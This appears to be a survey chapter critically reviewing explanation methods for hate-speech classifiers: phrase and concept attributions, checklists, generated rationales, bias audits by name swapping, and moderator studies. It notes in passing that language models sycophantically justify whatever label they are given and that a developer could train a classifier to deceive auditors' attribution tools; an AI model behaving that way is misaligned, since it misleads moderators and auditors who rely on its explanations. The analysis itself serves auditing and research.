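Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) extends Integrated Gradients (IG) from words to phrases. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, applied it to hate speech. A parser first divides each sentence into nested grammatical phrases. For each phrase S, the program then calculates

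IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + α(x − x′)) · u_S dα

Here u_S is a vector of length 1 that points from the baseline towards the post but changes only the embeddings of the words in S. The program divides the absolute value of IDG(S) by the sum of the absolute values for all phrases and words, which gives the phrase's *dividend*. A phrase's score is its own dividend plus the dividends of all the phrases and words inside it, so the whole post always scores 1.

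IDG(S) equals the sum of the IG scores in the phrase, divided by the length of the change in its embeddings. The dividend therefore adds no information about interactions to the IG scores, although the thesis presents it as a measure of how the words in a phrase interact. In the constructed classifier, "Ruritanian thieves" gets 4 points only because both words are present, and IG gives each word 2. A different classifier could give 2 points for each word separately, and IG would again give each word 2. IDG would give each word a dividend of 0.29 and the phrase 0.41 in both cases, so these scores can't show which classifier combines the words.

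Ballestero Ribó trained BERT on HateXplain to separate hateful from normal posts, leaving out the offensive ones, and compared the explanations on posts the model classified correctly. To test faithfulness, he removed or kept all words whose share of the total score exceeded a threshold, and averaged the results over every threshold from 0 to 1. Higher values are better in every column.

| Scores | AUPRC with human rationales | Average comprehensiveness | 1 minus the average sufficiency drop |
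|---|---|---|---|
| IG, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IDG, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| IDG, phrases | Not tested | 0.13 | 0.72 |

On single words, IDG agreed best with the annotators and was the least faithful by both measures. But averaging over thresholds favors methods that concentrate their scores. For example, if 20 words each have a share of 0.05, the average comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.05. SHAP may therefore lead because its scores are more concentrated, as Dhara and Sheth observed on their classifier, rather than because it ranks the words more accurately.

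The same problem affects the phrase scores, which look about as faithful as SHAP's word scores. Longer phrases receive larger shares, and removing one deletes more text. At the top of the grammatical tree, the program deletes the entire post at every threshold. Ballestero Ribó gives these upper levels less weight, but he doesn't compare the phrase scores with a rival method or with random scores. Their apparent faithfulness may mostly reflect how much text the program deletes.

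One of his examples is "My [slur] is so cutie", which BERT classified as hateful with 97% confidence. IDG scored "cutie" as evidence of hate but "is so cutie" as evidence against it. He takes this as a sign that the method can show how phrases combine. However, the formula gives the phrase a negative score only because the negative scores of its other words outweigh the positive score of "cutie".

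Phrases may still be easier to read than scattered words. "My bicycle is thrilled" makes more sense than "bicycle" alone, but the insinuation also depends on "Ruritanian" in the previous sentence. The smallest unit that contains both words is the whole post, whose score is always 1. The thesis gives no separate results for implicit hate, so there is no evidence that IDG explains it better than word scores do.

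### Scores for concepts

A concept score measures how strongly a classifier responds to an idea, such as "threat". To calculate one, a researcher collects posts that contain threats and posts that don't, and runs both sets through the classifier. A simple linear model then learns to separate the two sets by the numbers in one of the classifier's layers. The direction that leads from the other posts towards the threats is the *concept activation vector* v_c. Its score for a post is

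concept score = ∇f · v_c / ‖v_c‖

where f is the classifier's output. A positive score means that moving the post's internal representation towards "threat" would raise that output.

This approach suits implicit hate because the concept doesn't have to be tied to a particular word. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that pre-pandemic classifiers missed implicit anti-Asian abuse. They then used concept activation vectors to measure how sensitive such classifiers were to explicit and implicit abuse. They also developed a Degree of Explicitness score for single posts, which helped them choose implicitly abusive posts to add to the training data. A score like this can show that a classifier is generally insensitive to implicit abuse, but it doesn't explain what a particular joke implies.

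Concept activation vectors assume that a straight boundary can separate posts with the concept from posts without it. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, replaced the vector with a second neural network, g, that detects the concept. For a single concept, the *concept gradient* is

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

Suppose the classifier has only two internal numbers. Toxicity rises by 4 for each unit of the first and by 2 for each unit of the second. "Insult" rises by 2 for each unit of the first and does not depend on the second. The concept gradient is (2 × 4 + 0 × 2) / 2² = 2, so each additional point of "insult" comes with 2 points of toxicity.

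Garg and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 36,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and used the dataset's labels for obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit language and identity attacks as concepts. Among comments correctly classified as toxic, "insult" had the highest average concept gradient, at 0.091, compared with 0.046 for "identity attack". Identity attack is the concept closest to hate speech, but the concept network detected it poorly, with an F1 of 0.61, so low scores for it could come from that network rather than from the toxicity classifier.

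The published averages are also hard to interpret, because Garg and colleagues define them as averages of absolute values, yet many are negative. For harmless comments that the classifier got wrong, concept activation vectors gave "obscene" a score of 0.016, while the concept gradient gave it −0.030. They prefer the negative score because obscenity should count against a harmless label, and they suggest that concept activation vectors were misled by assuming a straight boundary. They may be right, but the expected sign only shows that the score is plausible. They also describe the concept gradient as more causal, although a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change inside the network. A stronger test would be to rewrite comments to make them more insulting and check whether the toxicity score rises as predicted.

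To study errors, they asked a language model to identify the words that had caused 232 misclassifications and to group those words. For each group, they then averaged the absolute concept gradients over comments containing its words. "Insult" scored highest for the first group, which they interpret as over-reliance on that concept. But the average included all comments with those words, not just the misclassified ones, so it doesn't show that "insult" caused the errors.

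Their next experiment came closer to testing implicit language. They trained a classifier on 4,000 comments, then added 1,000 generated toxic sentences that avoided the first group of words, such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener." On 200 comments from another source, errors rose from 18 to 24, although the paper's text claims that the added sentences reduced misclassifications. All six additional errors were harmless comments flagged as toxic, and the number of missed toxic comments stayed at nine. The increase could be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that toxic sentences without the listed words improved the classifier.

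### Checklists

Checklists break a decision into questions beforehand, so that it doesn't have to be explained afterwards. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post. Eight cover whether the post targets a protected group, is hostile to it, contains a slur, dehumanises the group, blames it for social problems, calls for its exclusion, threatens or wishes it harm, or incites violence. The other two cover whether the writer endorses the message and whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked.

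The model answers one question at a time, with a short rationale and some examples to guide it, and is never asked whether the post is hate speech. If it refuses to answer or gives an unusable reply, the program picks "yes" or "no", whichever has the higher probability under the model. A decision tree trained on labelled posts then turns the ten answers into a label. It might check for a slur first, then for endorsement, then for a threat.

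This design covers two of the gaps in word scores, because the checklist includes questions about the target and endorsement. However, the answers don't name the target or state the implication. For the bicycle joke, even ten correct answers would not include the implied claim, "Ruritanians steal".

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with asking the same language model directly whether a post was hateful. With the checklist, the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters rose from 0.605 to 0.802 on HateXplain. But the decision tree had learned from labelled posts in other datasets, while the direct question included no examples, so the improvement isn't due only to splitting the decision into questions.

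A fairer comparison is with fine-tuning, where the language model itself learns from the labels. The results below are for Mistral with 24 billion parameters.

| Training dataset | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuning, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuning, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
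| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The Mistral fine-tuned on HateXplain did badly on other datasets, but this seems to be an exception, since a smaller Mistral reached 0.862. Across eight language models and three training datasets, the checklist did better on unfamiliar datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons. Girón and colleagues emphasise that the checklist keeps more of its original performance when the dataset changes. It does in most cases, partly because its original score is lower.

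Some of the test datasets contain implicit hate, but the comparison does not report results for it separately. The trees may work less well on it, because the questions that influenced them most were about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. Questions about hostility and perceived harm had little influence, though a reader could recognise both in the bicycle joke, which contains no slur or threat. Girón and colleagues suggest that such general questions add little because a dehumanising post is nearly always hostile too. That explanation fits explicit hate better than insinuation. The slur question also became more important as the language models grew, perhaps because larger models recognise more slurs.

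Their clearest example of indirect hostility is a post that calls its readers "lunatics", complains about "anti-police rhetoric" and imagines armed Muslims attacking a pride parade. The dataset labelled it harmless, but the checklist labelled it hateful with a confidence of 0.57, and Girón and colleagues agree with the checklist. The hateful label may be defensible, but it depended on a doubtful first answer. The language model answered "yes" to the slur question and justified this with words such as "lunatics", which isn't a slur against a protected group.

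In another example, a rap lyric contained a [slur] and a reference to killing, but the checklist classified it as harmless because the language model treated it as a quotation. A word map could not have shown the distinction between quoted and direct speech. The decision was close, with a confidence of 0.51, and the dataset labelled the lyric hateful.

The path through the tree is faithful in a way that attributions are not, because it is the calculation that produced the label. A developer can change the endorsement answer from "no" to "yes" and see whether the label changes. But the path doesn't show how the language model reached its answers. If the model answers "yes" to the dehumanisation question whenever a post contains "Muslims", a developer reading the checklist would see a reasonable question and its answer, but not the bias. To find it, the developer would still have to alter the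 post, for example by replacing the group's name, and ask the question again.

### Written reasons for a known verdict

A written reason can name the target of a post, state what the post implies and explain whether its writer endorses that implication. In Chain of Explanation, the method of Huang and colleagues, a language model receives the post, a statement that it is hateful and the name of the group it targets, then completes the sentence "It is hateful because:".

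One study trained five small language models on tweets from Latent Hatred and compared their output with the implied statements that annotators had written. Its main measure was BLEU-1, which scores from 0 to 100 how many of the generated words also appear in the human statement. The best model, BART, scored 61.8 with the full input and 43.2 with only the tweet.

Nearly all of that gain came from the name of the target group. Without the name, BART's score fell to 45.5, while removing the confirmation that the tweet was hateful made almost no difference (61.9). The name may help the model understand the tweet, but it also raises the score directly. If the human-written statement is "Ruritanians steal bicycles", a model given the word "Ruritanians" can copy one of the three words without understanding the joke.

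A wrong explanation can therefore score well on BLEU-1. One tweet claimed that illegal immigrants are not Americans, and the annotator wrote "Illegal immigrants should get deported". BART generated "Immigrants are taking over society", a common accusation that the tweet did not make. A moderator who read only BART's sentence would misunderstand the tweet.

Huang and colleagues also had three research assistants rate explanations from 1 to 7. BART's explanations averaged 4.48 for informativeness and 4.34 for clarity, against 5.20 and 4.53 for the human statements. These averages cover 68 of 100 samples, because the researchers discarded those on which the raters disagreed too much. Even on the remaining samples, agreement between raters was only 0.35 by Krippendorff's alpha. Among crowd workers, whom the researchers had tried first, it was 0.14. BLEU-1 correlated with informativeness at 0.31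 but had no statistically significant correlation with clarity.

These ratings measure plausibility. Chain of Explanation cannot faithfully explain a classifier's decision, because it uses no classifier and the verdict is supplied in the input. If a classifier wrongly flagged "My neighbour is Ruritanian" and a program passed the post on labelled as hateful, the model would have to complete "It is hateful because:" and could produce a convincing stereotype that neither the writer nor the classifier had used.

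More background might not prevent this. A note that people often accuse Ruritanians of theft could help a model detect the insult in the bicycle joke, but it could also make the model wrongly flag "My Ruritanian neighbour borrowed my bicycle" as an insult. A note that the writer is known for absurd humour could make the model miss a real insult. Researchers therefore need to test added background on both harmless and hateful posts.

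### Written reasons alongside a prediction

SMARTER, by Nghiem and colleagues, gives a language model the post and the definitions of the possible labels, but doesn't tell it which one applies. The model writes a reason followed by a label. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 and a version of T5 on a general collection of offensive posts with explanations, then on a few examples from each test dataset.

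Next, they had each model write reasons for the correct label and for every incorrect one. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the reason for the correct label. With three possible labels, 100 posts provide 200 comparisons without further human annotation.

The table gives macro-F1 for two tasks on Latent Hatred. The first is to distinguish explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless posts, and the second is to sort implicit hate into its six categories. "Small sample" means 256 examples per label, which is 7% of the training data for the first task and 57% for the second.

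| Model | Explicit, implicit or harmless | Six categories of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, SMARTER, small sample | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| T5, SMARTER, small sample | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama, all training data, no reasons | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-chat, no examples | 0.51 | 0.58 |

SMARTER beat ordinary training on the first task but not on the second. The results don't establish that writing reasons caused the improvement, because SMARTER also used the general collection of offensive posts. On HateXplain, training on that collection and the preference training each added about 0.06 to Llama's macro-F1.

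Training T5 on Llama's explanations of another 128 posts per label raised its macro-F1 to 0.66 on the first task and 0.61 on the six categories, slightly higher than when it used the same total number of posts but only its own explanations. T5's explanations did not consistently improve Llama's performance.

The training method shows why a fluent reason may not be faithful. It relies on what Nghiem and colleagues call the models' sycophantic tendency, meaning that a model will generate a justification for whatever label it receives. If the bicycle joke is labelled implicit hate, the model can generate a reason based on the stereotype of theft, and if the joke is labelled harmless, it can generate one in which the writer is playfully giving feelings to a bicycle. Both reasons sound sensible, so neither is evidence of how the model would have classified the joke on its own.

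The researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reason supported the predicted label. It judged that 97.3% of the reasons from the SMARTER version of Llama did so on the three-label task, and 98.1% on the six categories. One of the researchers checked 150 of these judgements and nearly always agreed. But a coherent argument for a wrong label also passes this test. Since the macro-F1 on the six categories was only 0.60, many of the reasons that passed must have supported incorrect labels. In a separate comparison, which also measured how convincing the reasons were, crowd workers preferred Llama's reasons to T5's by 73 to 25 for harmless HateXplain posts but had no clear preference for hateful ones.

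Because the model generates its reason before the label, researchers could test whether the reason affects the label by replacing it with one that supports a different label. If the model still generated the original label, it probably did not rely on the reason. Researchers could also change "bicycle" to "sister" in the joke and have the model generate a new reason. If the new reason still included the claim that the writer calls Ruritanians thieves, the model would be responding to the group's name rather than the insinuation.

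## Using highlights to audit classifiers and support moderators

Auditors can also test a classifier for bias directly by replacing one group's name with another. If "My neighbour is Ruritanian" gets a higher toxicity score than the same sentence about another people, the name alone caused the difference. Wang and colleagues used such swaps to check whether highlights can point an auditor to biased predictions. Some kinds of highlights can, but they are much less reliable for choosing between classifiers. For moderators, who judge posts rather than classifiers, experiments show smaller benefits and at least one clear risk.

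### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments. They also asked Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) whether each comment was toxic. The comments came from Civil Comments and a second dataset from Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned one of seven groups: Black people, white people, women, men, Christians, Muslims or Jews.

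For each comment x, the researchers swapped the group's name and calculated the *individual unfairness*:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x with another group's name)|

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it gave the original comment. Suppose a comment about Muslims has a toxicity score of 0.80, and the score is 0.60 when "Christians" replaces "Muslims" and 0.70 when "Jews" does. The average of the other two scores is 0.65, so the individual unfairness is 0.15.

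They then measured the classifier's apparent *reliance* on the identity term by the term's attribution score. If a comment contained several identity terms, they used the score with the largest absolute value. A useful attribution method should give high reliance where individual unfairness is high, so they calculated the correlation between the two. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

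The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments from a comparison of 16 variants of attribution methods. "Norm" and "mean" are two ways of combining a token's embedding scores, and only the mean keeps the direction of the token's effect.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
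| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 |
| IG, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| IG, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.7 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | Not tested | 16.1 |

Occlusion, which hides a word and records the change in output, did best on BERT, and gradient norms did best on Qwen3-4B. Both did much better than SHAP, which is evidence against rejecting gradient methods in general. But even the best correlation on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness.

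The means did worse than the norms for every gradient method, though IG's mean was fairly good on BERT. Wang and colleagues think the means fail because they depend on getting the direction of each word's effect right. The test may also put the means at a disadvantage, because individual unfairness has no direction. If scores of 0.3 and −0.3 both go with a 15-point difference, the signed scores can't track it. The researchers also took the absolute value of the occlusion scores, but they report no such version of the means.

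A method's faithfulness did not predict how well it detected bias. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through BERT's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness but only a middling correlation, while absolute occlusion had almost no comprehensiveness and the highest correlation. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words and on what happens when some are masked, whereas individual unfairness depends on one kind of word and on what happens when another replaces it. A faithfulness score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to look for bias.

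Some of the correlation may come from the classifier's uncertainty. As a classifier becomes more certain, the same change in the logit moves the probability less, and the gradient of the probability shrinks too. If the attributions explain the probability, as the paper's notation implies, they would correlate with individual unfairness even if the classifier relied on the group's name equally in every comment. Raw scores worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation. To find out how much the highlights add, researchers could compare them with a ranking by uncertainty alone.

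An auditor with a list of group names can also skip the attributions and swap the names directly. With two groups, this takes one extra classifier run per comment. Occlusion needs a run for every word, and on Qwen3-4B it took 4.2 seconds per comment, compared with 1.8 for IG and 0.24 for the plain gradient. Highlights would be more useful for finding biases nobody had thought to look for, but the experiment measured only the scores of listed words. But the list doesn't have to be complete. When the researchers measured reliance on a handful of pronouns such as "he" and "her" and calculated unfairness with 222 words per gender, the correlations hardly changed.

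Wang and colleagues' results apply to identity terms and may not extend to slurs. They removed comments with slurs because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic, so their experiment can't show whether gradients overstate a slur's importance relative to its context.

They also left out reasoning models and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, because the attributions fell mainly on the intermediate steps rather than the comment. This is a serious gap, since many current language models generate such steps before they answer. For these models, the highlights on a comment could be faint even if the comment influenced every step.

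### Comparing and retraining classifiers

A developer with several versions of a classifier might choose the one that gives identity terms the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each language model, most of which used a different method for reducing bias. They ranked the versions by the average absolute score of identity terms in 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on other comments.

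No attribution method ranked the versions reliably. Swapping group names in the same 200 to 500 comments worked better, and it ranked the language model versions in exactly the right order. A random order of four versions would be right one time in 24, so the exact match is limited evidence, but swapping names is still a better guide than the highlights and takes less computation. The researchers suspect that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so that a score of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in two versions.

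Individual unfairness also misses some kinds of bias. For comments about religion, swapping the group changed ordinary BERT's confidence by only 1.3 points on average, but its rates of missed toxic comments for Christians, Muslims and Jews differed from the average by a total of 31 points. Reducing one kind of bias can also increase another. When the researchers added copies of the training comments with the racial groups swapped, individual unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10 to 18 points. Neither highlights nor swaps predicted these gaps between groups better than chance.

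The scores were more useful in training. Like Liu and Avci in 2019, Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for high scores on identity terms, but they chose its strength by balancing accuracy against fairness. With most attribution methods, the penalty consistently narrowed the gap in missed toxic comments and reduced accuracy only slightly. The norm of gradient times input and the attention-based methods gave the best overall balance.

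The penalty did not reduce every bias. When based on one form of IG, it cut BERT's racial gap in missed toxic comments from 8.9 to 2.1 points but widened the gap in false alarms from 1.0 to 3.3, even in the version tuned to keep that gap small. Combining a penalty on gradient times input with balanced training data brought individual unfairness almost to 0. The researchers don't report accuracy for these combinations, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have an individual unfairness of 0.

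After such training, identity terms may look harmless on a map although the classifier still treats groups differently. Wang and colleagues repeated the search for biased predictions on BERT models trained with the penalties for race. Occlusion and most of the norms still found biased predictions about as well as before. Attention became much worse, especially if the penalty also used attention, and IG weakened when the penalty used gradients. An auditor should therefore not rely on the method the developer used in training. In these models, the lower attribution scores were a side effect of reducing bias. A developer who deliberately trained a model to deceive auditors might defeat more of the methods.

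### Language models and people as auditors

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be simpler than calculating gradients. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mentioned race. They asked Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes or bias had influenced each prediction. In a separate test, they asked each model for the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and counted the prediction as biased if an identity term was among them. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms for the identity term.

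| Auditor | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged (points) | Average unfairness if not flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct judgement | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct judgement | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B judged predictions directly, the ones it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it flagged accounted for only about 17% of the total unfairness, compared with 98% for the half of predictions with the highest gradient norms. GPT-OSS-120B had no access to Qwen3-4B's internal calculations, so it had to judge from the comment and the answer alone. Newer models may judge better, but they would have the same limitation.

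The researchers also ran a small experiment with six human annotators and 48 comments about race. The annotators first judged each comment's toxicity. They then saw three attribution maps of the same prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for absolute occlusion, 0.40 for attention, 0.34 for ordinary occlusion and 0.25 for SHAP. For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.12 with the norm and −0.08 with the mean.

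The annotators found the norm of gradient times input the easiest map to interpret, yet it was one of the least helpful. Four of the six said that maps without direction made bias easier to detect. But every annotator saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether the maps helped them identify biased predictions better than reading the comment alone would have.

### Highlights in moderation decisions

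The largest experiment on highlights and toxicity decisions found no gain in accuracy (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*). The 480 crowdworkers, recruited in August 2018, each read 48 Wikipedia comments and estimated what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The correct answer for each comment came from 54 other workers.

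Some participants also saw a classifier's prediction, highlights or both. The researchers wanted to know whether highlights help people overrule the classifier's mistakes without also overruling its correct predictions, so they chose many comments that it had got wrong. The classifier's predicted range was right for only 37.5% of the comments. The highlights came from an attention model that classifies a comment using only the words it selects, so they were not gradient attributions.

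| What participants saw | Correct range | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and listed toxic words | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

The paper calls the middle columns false negative and false positive rates, but these two columns and accuracy add up to 100%. They evidently show how often participants rated a comment less or more toxic than the consensus.

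None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the experiment was designed to detect differences of about 5 points and could have missed smaller ones. Highlights on their own did lead participants to underrate the toxicity of more comments and overrate it in fewer. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted words and gave less attention to the rest, which sometimes contained the evidence of toxicity. When the classifier classified a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted nothing, and participants seldom questioned the absence of highlights.

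This is a particular concern for implicit hate. If a classifier misses the bicycle joke, its map is likely to be blank, and a moderator may take the blank map to mean that the joke is harmless. The experiment did not separate explicit from implicit comments, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Showing participants a prediction slowed them by 1.7 seconds per comment, but adding highlights removed the delay. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words worked as well as those from the attention model, although the comparison was weak because about half of the comments had few or no highlights of either kind.

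Highlights may also make moderation less distressing. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 crowdworkers to check 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had flagged as hateful. Half were labeled hateful in the dataset. Some participants saw only the tweet, others a LIME map, and others a *counterfactual*, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier no longer flagged. Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task. The total rose by 1.7 points with the maps and 3.4 with the tweets alone.

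Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps let people look at a few words without taking in the hostile meaning of the whole tweet. That may be a relief, but people who don't take in the whole tweet are likely to miss an insinuation.

They also report that maps led to more accurate decisions than counterfactuals, but their figures are inconsistent. The printed averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the reported effect is a third of one. Both averages are also below the 50% that a participant would get by calling every tweet hateful. The study's significant results are weak evidence because their p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05 and the study made many comparisons.

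A counterfactual that helps an auditor can mislead a moderator. In one example, deleting the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" was enough to make the classifier call the tweet harmless, although the tweet still insulted Chinese people as cowards. This shows an auditor that the classifier depended on the hashtag, but a moderator could wrongly conclude that the rest of the tweet was acceptable. Participants who saw counterfactuals also agreed somewhat more with negative statements about China and South Korea afterwards than participants who saw only the tweets. Asian participants reported more discomfort with the counterfactuals than others did.

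Crowdworkers are a poor substitute for professional moderators, who already know the rules. In the Snapchat experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, highlighted and tagged passages made nine of the 25 moderators significantly faster and three slower, with no clear change for the other 13. The three who slowed down had all seen the tagged posts first, before they were used to posts of this kind. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with deliberately wrong explanations. The best published model for generating such passages had an F1 of only 0.53, so a real system might do worse than the human-made tags in this experiment.

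Written explanations may help more with subtle posts, because they can state the implication. *BiasX* reports that explanations of the implied bias helped crowdworkers recognise hard cases of toxicity.

The gain in *BiasX* (2023) was 7.2% when experts wrote the explanations but only 2.4% when a model generated them. Changing the post itself to protect readers risks making the hate seem less severe to them, as happened in *HateBuffer* (2025), an experiment with 80 participants in which a program softened hateful comments.

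A more recent preregistered experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026) compares a toxicity label alone with lists of features and short explanations of behaviour in a conversation. None of its conditions highlights words by attribution score, so the best evidence on such highlights still comes from older classifiers.

### Quoted and reclaimed slurs

Suppose a classifier flags "A man on the bus called my brother a [slur], so I reported him." The attribution map shows [slur] in deep red. If the classifier relied on the slur, the map is faithful, but it explains only why the classifier flagged the post. A hurried moderator could take the red word as evidence that the post is hateful and remove a victim's complaint.

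The map can't help a moderator tell an attack from a quotation if it looks the same for both. Suppose 100 flagged posts contain the slur, of which 70 are attacks and 30 are quotations or reclaimed uses. If [slur] is deep red in all 100, the chance that any one post is an attack is still 70% after the moderator has seen the map. A moderator who becomes more confident has mistaken the classifier's reliance on the word for additional evidence. The problem is realistic, because the classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021 flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones.

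Whether moderators make this mistake is uncertain. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful, but the professional moderators in their own study did not become less accurate. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, highlights made people less likely to overrate toxicity. But neither experiment reports separate results for quoted or reclaimed slurs, where the highlighted word is most misleading.

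Researchers could test this directly by showing moderators attacks, quotations and reclaimed uses that contain the same slur, with highlights for half of the moderators and without them for the rest. If highlights mislead moderators, those who see them should remove more of the harmless posts. Platforms could reduce the risk by asking moderators to decide before they see the highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest this order to stop people from deferring to the classifier, though it would also lose much of the time that highlights save.

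### Checking a map dominated by a slur

When a slur dominates a map, an auditor can follow up by testing the classifier with altered posts. Suppose two classifiers both give the joke with the slur a logit of 4.0, and [slur] is the only dark word in both maps. The figures below are invented, and a classifier flags a post when its logit is above 0.

| Post | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
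| "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Another student moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my sister is thrilled." | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| "A man on the bus called my brother a [slur], so I reported him." | 3.6 | −1.0 |

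The auditor should begin by comparing methods on the original post, for example the gradient norm, IG with two baselines, SHAP and occlusion, all applied to the same logit. If the slur dominates only one map, the method or its settings are the likely cause. Even if it dominates all of them, the classifier may still use the context, because each method gives one score per word and can divide a joke's contribution among several words, leaving each with a small score.

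The next step is to replace the slur. The first classifier passes the joke when the slur is replaced with "Ruritanian", but the second still flags it. The second classifier doesn't flag the version with "student", which implies nothing about Ruritanians, so it needs a reference to the group to flag the joke.

The auditor then keeps the slur and replaces the context. The first classifier flags the complaint about the man on the bus almost as strongly as the joke, so it reacts to the slur regardless of how the writer uses it. The second does not flag the complaint. A thorough check would also include reclaimed uses of the slur and posts that discuss it.

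Finally, the auditor tests matched posts without any slur. Changing "bicycle" to "sister" in the Ruritanian version lowers the second classifier's logit by 2.9, but the first's by only 0.1. The second classifier evidently responds to the insinuation, so its map was misleading. The first classifier's map was accurate, and the classifier itself is at fault. The auditor needs the "sister" version to rule out the possibility that the second classifier flags every mention of Ruritanians.

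One set of posts is not enough, because a classifier may have learned one slur or stereotype and not others. If it passes all 10 quotations in a test, its true rate of false alarms on similar quotations could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 quotations, the limit falls to 6%. People should also read every altered post, since a replacement can change the meaning in unintended ways.

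Published experiments support parts of this procedure, such as swapping group names, but no study seems to have tested it as a whole. If the auditor finds a fault and the developer retrains the classifier, the auditor should test it again on the altered posts and on new ones the developer has not seen. A fainter highlight on a slur would not be enough to show that the fault is fixed, because attribution scores from two versions of a classifier are not reliably comparable.
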